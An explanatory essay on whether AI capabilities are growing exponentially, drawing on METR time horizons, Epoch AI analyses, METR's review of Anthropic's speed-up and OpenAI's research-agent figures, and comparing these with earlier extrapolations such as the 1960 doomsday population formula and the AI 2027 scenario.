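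A fifth study provides better evidence of motivated reasoning. Meikle gave 639 people statements about what computers would be able to do, such as completing most human tasks by 2060. Some people read only the prediction, while others also read that it would free humans to pursue their passions or that it would cause mass unemployment. Agreement was 4.16 for the prediction alone, 4.15 with the welcome consequence and 3.66 with the unwelcome one. Adding either consequence makes the claim more specific and so less likely to be true, but only the unwelcome one clearly reduced agreement, so some of the resistance seems to come from what people want. A last study, with 909 participants, again found less agreement with unwelcome outcomes, but did not find that a faster growth rate strengthened this resistance.

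### When expecting a slowdown is sensible

A low estimate is clearly a mistake only if the question fixes the growth rate for the whole period. If a bank promises 10% interest every year for 40 years, the final balance has one correct value. But Meikle's participants chose the rate at which computers were becoming more intelligent each year, and Meikle then applied it for half a century. Someone could sincerely choose 50% and still doubt that any technology would keep up that rate for so long, so an implausible result would give them a reason to question the extrapolation.

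The third study by Lammers and colleagues has a similar problem. Participants who forecast fewer cases than five doublings would produce may have misunderstood the arithmetic, or they may have correctly expected restrictions to slow the virus. Guessing in steps moved people's forecasts closer to a pure extrapolation, but didn't necessarily make them more accurate.

Forecasting that a trend will weaken is called trend damping. People do this with many kinds of data, and Harvey and Reimers argued in 2013 that it can be a sensible adaptation, because many trends outside the laboratory do weaken. Schonger and Sele also point out that exponential models may fit a process only during some periods, and that straight lines predict reasonably well in many problems.

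The sigmoid from the first table is an example of this. At step 6 its value is 60, and it has been rising by about 22 per step since step 4. Suppose one forecaster keeps adding 22 per step while another keeps doubling. By step 10 the sigmoid has reached 506. The first forecaster predicts 148, too low by a factor of 3.4, and the second predicts 960, too high by a factor of 1.9, so doubling is closer in proportion. By step 14 the sigmoid has reached 943. The first forecaster predicts 236, too low by a factor of 4, and the second predicts 15,360, too high by a factor of 16. The first forecaster still misunderstood the growth, but made the smaller error because the sigmoid was close to its ceiling.

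In one of Meikle's examples, damping may have made the public's forecast more accurate than an expert's. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Meikle that self-driving cars would probably cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States by 2025 or 2030, and said he was more pessimistic than most experts. In a pilot survey, 100 members of the public gave a median date of 2055. Meikle presented this as a sign that people were unprepared for rapid progress, but 2025 has passed and people still drive most of the miles.

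Someone who looks at METR's chart and expects AI to complete month-long tasks only in 2040 may be underestimating exponential growth, or may expect progress to slow. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking when AI would reach month-long tasks if the doubling time stayed the same, and whether the person expects it to stay the same. A wrong answer to the first question would show exponential growth bias, which a short lesson might correct. Answering "no" to the second is a forecast about AI, which can't be tested by experiments with duckweed and bank accounts.

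## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially and how long that can last

On the published tests, AI capability has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and the growth sped up in 2024. It may have sped up again since late 2025, but most of the evidence for that comes from one company's unreleased models. How long the growth will last is much less certain.

### The trend in late 2026

METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall in between. In May the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months. In a year, a horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

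*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days. According to the post, METR had already suspected a speed-up in its original paper but had only six data points to support it.

The growth extends beyond software. METR analysed nine benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found rates of improvement broadly similar to its original seven-month doubling time, though time horizons in some of these areas are far shorter.

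The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in nearly a straight line, by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This agrees well with the estimates from the Security Institute and Anthropic. However, the five-point rule comes from models that METR had also tested, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

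Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for a speed-up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than measuring how well each curve matches the data it was fitted to.

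On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. A straight line on these scales means exponential growth in task length, so the result is consistent with exponential growth whose rate changed once, in 2024. But several curves that keep accelerating also predicted the data well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

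WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison could show a speed-up but wasn't designed to detect a sigmoid.

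### From 16 hours to a working month

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which would have to double about 5.8 times to reach a month. The table shows when each horizon would reach one month, counting from March 2026.

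| Doubling time | One-month horizon at 50% success | One-month horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) |

Even the latest of these dates is slightly earlier than mid-2029, the central estimate Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025 for 50% success, and horizons have grown faster than their original trend line.

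The starting point is unreliable, though, because METR's suite no longer had enough hard tasks. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already solve some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell how much better Opus 4.6 was than its predecessors, or whether the apparent speed-up was a statistical artefact.

Suppose a test has five 16-hour tasks and a model completes them all. A model with a true success rate of only 55% would do this about one time in twenty, so the result rules out very little above that rate. With β set to 1 in METR's formula, the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the length of the task. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a horizon of about 20 hours (a 55% success rate) and with one of about 300 hours (95%), which is well past a working month.

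The longer tasks that METR added in November should reduce this problem. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd estimated indirectly, using Anthropic's capability index, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If the horizon is 35 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach one month after about 2.3 doublings, or nine months. But Todd's estimate extrapolates the relationship between index points and hours beyond the tasks used to establish it.

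The jump in spring 2026 may also have been smaller than it first seemed. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview would mean six months of progress in two, and called this a key thing to watch. METR put the horizon at about half that length. Todd also considered that the jump could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, since the model cost about five times as much. A company can bring progress forward by using more computing power, but it can't keep making such large increases.

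### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR's own sigmoid fit had put the inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues' result is partly explained by how they measured error. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting two minutes instead of one counts the same as predicting four hours instead of two. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. In minutes, the first mistake counts as 1 and the second as 14,400. The newest models therefore determine almost the whole fit, and the curve can be wrong about the early years by a large factor while adding almost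 nothing to the total error. This makes the fit weak evidence about whether growth was exponential over the whole period.

A sigmoid reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before the estimated inflection point and had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the fitted ceiling was probably a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, already had a horizon of nearly five hours. A month after the paper appeared, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

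Ge and colleagues also propose a more complicated model, in which ability has two parts. One is the ability of the base model, which comes from more data and larger models. The other is reasoning, which multiplies it:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b and r are sigmoids that depend on the release date t, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

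On this account, growth kept looking exponential because reasoning took off just as base models were slowing down. This explanation is sensible and fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models drove the speed-up. But the plateau depends on the assumption that growth has only two parts, base models and reasoning. A third, such as AI that helps with AI research, would start another rise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built into their model unless a breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will.

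They also prove a theorem about a simpler case, in which ability is the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first of these points, every factor grows roughly like eˣ, so the product grows like e^(kx). The growth rate then falls as each factor levels off, so the curve can only get flatter on a logarithmic chart. METR's line got steeper in 2024. The simple case can't reproduce this, but the fitted formula can, because its reasoning term adds almost nothing at first and then grows quickly.

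The paper's two-part model had a mean squared error of 204 with sigmoids and 2,875 with exponentials, which seems to favour sigmoids. But METR's single exponential scored 340, and the two-part exponential could match it almost exactly if its reasoning term were tiny. The two-part exponential did so much worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks but measured its error on horizons. They acknowledge that comparisons of this kind aren't fair.

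Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible.

The blogger Scott Alexander was less generous in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which puts the paper first in a list of misidentified sigmoids because the next AI model released didn't follow the predicted curve. That criticism of the single sigmoid is fair. The early results count less clearly against the two-part model, since it agreed with METR's exponential until July 2026 and both were too low. METR's original line, which doubles every 207 days and reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2029, would have been at only about four hours in mid-2026. Capability indexes were still rising in the autumn, so the plateau that the two-part model predicts after July hasn't appeared so far.

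### Lindy's law

Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that we can't predict from this alone when it will happen. He thinks the best way to predict it is to understand what drives the growth, as epidemiologists can with an infection. He says people who treat AI progress as a mystery should use Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

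The rule assumes that people observe the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two more years, at least 7/9 of its life is already over, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander gets the same figure by assuming that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last far longer than the rest. For a trend that has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another s years is

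1 − (T / (T + s))^α

where α is the shape of the distribution. The higher α is, the rarer long-lived trends are, and an α of 1 gives Alexander's 22%. The table shows how the chance of an end within two years depends on α and on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 10% | 18% | 33% |
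| 2019, the start of METR's data | 7 years | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the shorter doubling time | 2 years | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Late 2025, the possible speed-up at Anthropic | 1 year | 42% | 67% | 89% |

Alexander says the best guess is that a mysterious trend will keep its current shape for as long as it already has. METR's trend last changed in 2024, when the doubling time fell. By Alexander's rule, the present trend, which is about two years old, has an even chance of changing within the next two years. That change could be a further speed-up, so the chance of a slowdown in that time is less than 50%.

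The estimate also depends on α. When α is 1, a trend that has lasted seven years has a median of seven years left, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If Alexander's "on average, another seven years" is literally an average, α has to be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years rises to 40%. He admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

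People also start arguing about a trend once it has become impressive, not at a random moment. Most of the growth in any exponential comes near its end, so the real chance that this one ends soon may be higher than the formula gives. But forecasters do know something about what drives AI progress. According to Alexander, those who study it closely think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

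Even on Alexander's assumptions, the trend may end before it reaches a one-month horizon. If the trend is seven years old and α is 1, the chance of this is 11% for the 10-month projection and 21% for the 22-month one. If the trend is two years old, the chances are 29% and 48%.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Evidence about what drives the growth would be more useful than a rule about lifetimes. METR got unusual access to such evidence in 2026, when its staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its report on 5 November.

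The report's main measurement, according to the passages that thezvi quotes, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If index points track doublings of the time horizon, this speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it.

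METR estimates that Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It very tentatively estimates that AI used in research accounts for about 80% of the increase. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that use of AI.

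The public evidence for AI's share is weak. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubts this lower estimate too.

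Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. An eightfold increase in code could, for example, double output if coding accounts for a third of research and the rest stays the same. A standard economic formula multiplies inputs raised to the power of their shares, so output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2.

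In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. But it says that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together (METR's report, reprinted in translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

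METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, causes other than AI may deserve more of the credit, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam agrees with the last point, attributing much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He adds that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration in Garicano and Imas's analysis. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates may have risen again recently and further automation could speed up research even more.

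### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI reported a much smaller increase than Anthropic two weeks later. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, progress has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 1.9 times at Anthropic.

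The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with the company's own earlier rate from March 2024, before reasoning models came out and while Anthropic may have been behind its rivals. OpenAI's baseline is the rate for the whole field since late 2024, when reasoning models had already raised it. Anthropic's 1.9 may therefore include part of the speed-up that Epoch AI found across the industry. If so, it overstates how much progress in the best models as a group has sped up since 2025.

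Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The index rose much less steeply than it should have if more agent work translated directly into faster progress, but the index figure covers the period since August 2025, most of which came before this increase, and research done in October may take months to affect a finished model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

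Agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose between March and October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. It went from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough time horizons if every task is treated as taking the geometric midpoint of its group, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones.

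| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, and its October value matches the one Naam calculated. The same data can support both rapid exponential growth and Naam's view that progress on real work is slow, because agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time but not much better at finishing short tasks reliably. The calculation is rough because it draws each curve through two points and extends it to much shorter tasks. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

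People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### What would speed growth up, and what would stop it

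Whether AI's help with research makes growth faster than exponential depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose that people make an improvement of size 1, and that the better AI then produces a further improvement of size r. That leads to another of size r², and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.2, the loop multiplies what people achieve by 1.25, and if r is 0.8, it multiplies it by five. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit and AI can sustain progress without new ideas from people. Naam estimates that the real loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which in this simple picture means an r of 0.1 to 0.2. METR's estimates suggest a stronger loop. If AI raised Anthropic's rate from 1.2 to 1.9 times its earlier level, r would be nearly 0.4, still well below 1.

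But r rises as AI takes over more kinds of research and falls as the easy improvements run out. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that progress could speed up further by default. Forecasts of when AI will take over the rest of this work vary widely. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa used a simple model, published as one of METR's *Notes*, to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, several years later than Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation.

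Work that is hard to automate may slow AI progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that such work takes up a growing share of researchers' time as AI speeds up everything else. If AI does 80% of the research ten times faster and people do the other 20% at the old speed, research overall becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast, unless AI took over some of the remaining 20%.

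Computing power also limits progress. A company with ten times as many ideas still needs computers to test them, and it may run out of money or chips before it runs out of ideas. *METR Time Horizons* describes a related limit in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50% increases it fiftyfold without spending more overall. It can't do that again, because using the entire budget would only double that share. The post therefore predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027.

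People could also slow progress deliberately, and a curve fitted to past progress can't predict whether they will. During METR's review, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

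METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of significant ones that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Those 12 months end in late 2027, before the slowest of the three projections reaches a one-month horizon even at 50% success.

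## How earlier extrapolations and AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the projections of a one-month time horizon before 2027, but many older forecasts can already be checked, and people got them wrong in both directions. Some people extended a trend long after it had stopped, while others repeatedly declared the end of a trend that continued.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois calculated when the human population would become infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual equation for growth, dN/dt = a · N, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Among fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as N rises, which produces a sigmoid. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different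 because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its living conditions and grow faster still:

a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

With this assumption, the equation has the solution

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted the constants K, k and t₀ to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Since k is almost 1, the formula is nearly a simple hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%. The press coverage included Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

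When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

For decades the formula looked too cautious. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula's predictions in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But growth had been slowing since the late 1960s, when population grew by about 2% a year, slightly faster than the formula required. The formula needed growth to reach 3% by 1994. Population's early lead hid the slowdown for about a quarter of a century, though it would have been visible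 much sooner in the growth rate than in the total.

The growth rate fell because people had fewer children as they became richer, moved to cities, stayed longer in school and gained access to contraception. Women now have just over two children on average, compared with about five in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted roughly this decline. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would halve the birth rate, and their date applied only if growth continued as before.

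The formula depended on a loop in which more people produced better technology, which supported more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this loop stopped when population growth slowed, because the supply of new researchers slowed too. He suggests that AI could restart it by letting people turn money into researchers, which is the idea behind recursive self-improvement.

Von Foerster and colleagues also had a bad reason for confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected to be right to within about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. But that 4% is measured in years. Their data covered fewer than five doublings of the population, and the formula fits infinitely many into the 69 years that followed.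 Extending METR's curve is much less reckless by this standard. METR's data already cover 7.6 doublings, from GPT-4's five minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours, and reaching a working month would take another 3.4.

### When growth became too expensive

In 2018 OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Seven more years at that rate would have multiplied it by another 27 million. A training run that cost $1 million at the start of those seven years would have cost about $2.4 trillion at the end, even if the price of computing had halved every two years.

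Epoch AI later estimated the long-run growth at four to five times a year, a doubling every five or six months. At 4.5 times a year, the increase over seven years is about 37,000-fold. Growth in the largest training run may have paused for a while. AI Futures Project's best guess in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but this is very uncertain because companies reveal so little.

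Extrapolations of the compute trend were therefore wrong by a factor of several hundred. It was also wrong to conclude that AI progress would slow along with compute growth, since METR's trend line got steeper in 2024 as companies found other ways to improve their models, particularly reasoning.

Engineers kept raising aircraft speed records in a similar way, by moving from propellers to successive kinds of jet engine. Astral Codex Ten cites this as a trend that did end, at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for anything faster. The record dates from 1976.

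### Trends that people cut short

Von Foerster's forecast failed because birth rates fell, and demographers later made the opposite mistake about that decline. The United Nations projected in country after country that it was about to level off, but it continued. Astral Codex Ten includes these projections in its list of misidentified sigmoids. Birth rates can't fall forever, and South Korea's may recently have stopped falling, but Colombia's and Chile's have not.

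A chart by A. E. Hoekstra shows that scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook repeatedly had annual solar power additions flattening out, while the real additions kept growing. The agency doesn't call these scenarios forecasts, because they assume governments will do only what they have already announced. Readers who used them as forecasts missed a feedback loop in which cheaper panels sold in larger numbers and larger production made them cheaper.

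### Forecasts of test scores

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts from the summer of 2021 with the best AI scores in June 2022. The forecasters gave probabilities in a contest on the platform Hypermind, which paid them for accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record was 6.9% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to reach 12.7%, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to deliberately altered images improved more slowly.

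Steinhardt had himself been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. AI reached that score three years early.

The MATH result was also partly luck. Google published the record-breaking score on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, they would have been too optimistic. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. But the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had no such limit, gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

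Forecasters can learn from such mistakes. In the following year's round, Steinhardt made his own predictions, and both scores fell well within his ranges, although the Hypermind crowd's forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

A larger tournament in 2022, which produced the lower of Véliz's two extinction estimates, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI progress, and the experts 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

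The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, who have made similar errors. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the report that the test had 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two.

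People who expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly perfect on two tests, too low on two and too high on one.

| Forecasters | Test | Median forecast | Result |
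|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
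| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Expert panel, for 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | at least 33% |

The respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. People can forecast next year's scores well and still disagree about what they mean for the next decade.

### A slowdown that experts assumed

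The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that errors can come from using an outdated growth rate. In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original rate. The experts expected exponential growth, but at the older rate, when recent measurements suggested a doubling time nearer four months. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

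The median expert also gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings. If that happens between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2030, each doubling takes almost three years. The two medians come from separate questions and needn't describe any one person's view, but together they imply that progress would slow sharply in 2027. Expecting such a slowdown looks more like trend damping than the errors people make with bank balances. The forecast could still prove right, though the superforecasters, with a median of 2028, assumed much less of a slowdown.

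### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

The AI Futures Project included numerical predictions in its scenario so that it could check them later. When it graded them in February 2026, it estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

The predictions varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are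 averaged. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category.

In an August update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. If progress continued at 75%, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The project defines this as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

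In the scenario, China has merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026 and given them priority for computing power, but the authors found no sign of this. They considered their forecast of public concern about AI their largest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. Mowshowitz later judged, largely from the speed-up at Anthropic, that progress was ahead of the scenario.

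*AI 2027* was not quite a forecast of the most likely dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a slightly more demanding coding milestone was 2030, so he expected real progress to be slower than in the scenario. Progress has since fallen behind the scenario's dates, though Lifland's own date may turn out to be too late.

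The AI Futures Project then moved its dates later during 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Too slow and too fast at once

The same progress can make one forecast look too cautious and another too aggressive. The expert panel expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while a model run matching the pace of *AI 2027* reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. If the horizon has doubled every four months since METR tested Mythos Preview in March, it would be about 15 hours in December, more than four times the experts' figure and an eighth of the scenario's.

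A benchmark score rises as soon as one company trains a model that does well on the test, but a scenario of transformation comes true only if many developments happen on time. A delay in any essential one delays everything after it. If ten developments each had an independent 90% chance of being on schedule, all ten would be on schedule only 35% of the time. Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a detailed scenario gives people specific claims to examine.

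The boldest claims about 2025 did badly. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which it grades as mostly false. Another forecaster put a 60% chance on an OpenAI reasoning model solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and none did. A single miss at 60% is a small error, but these claims went well beyond what the score trends implied.

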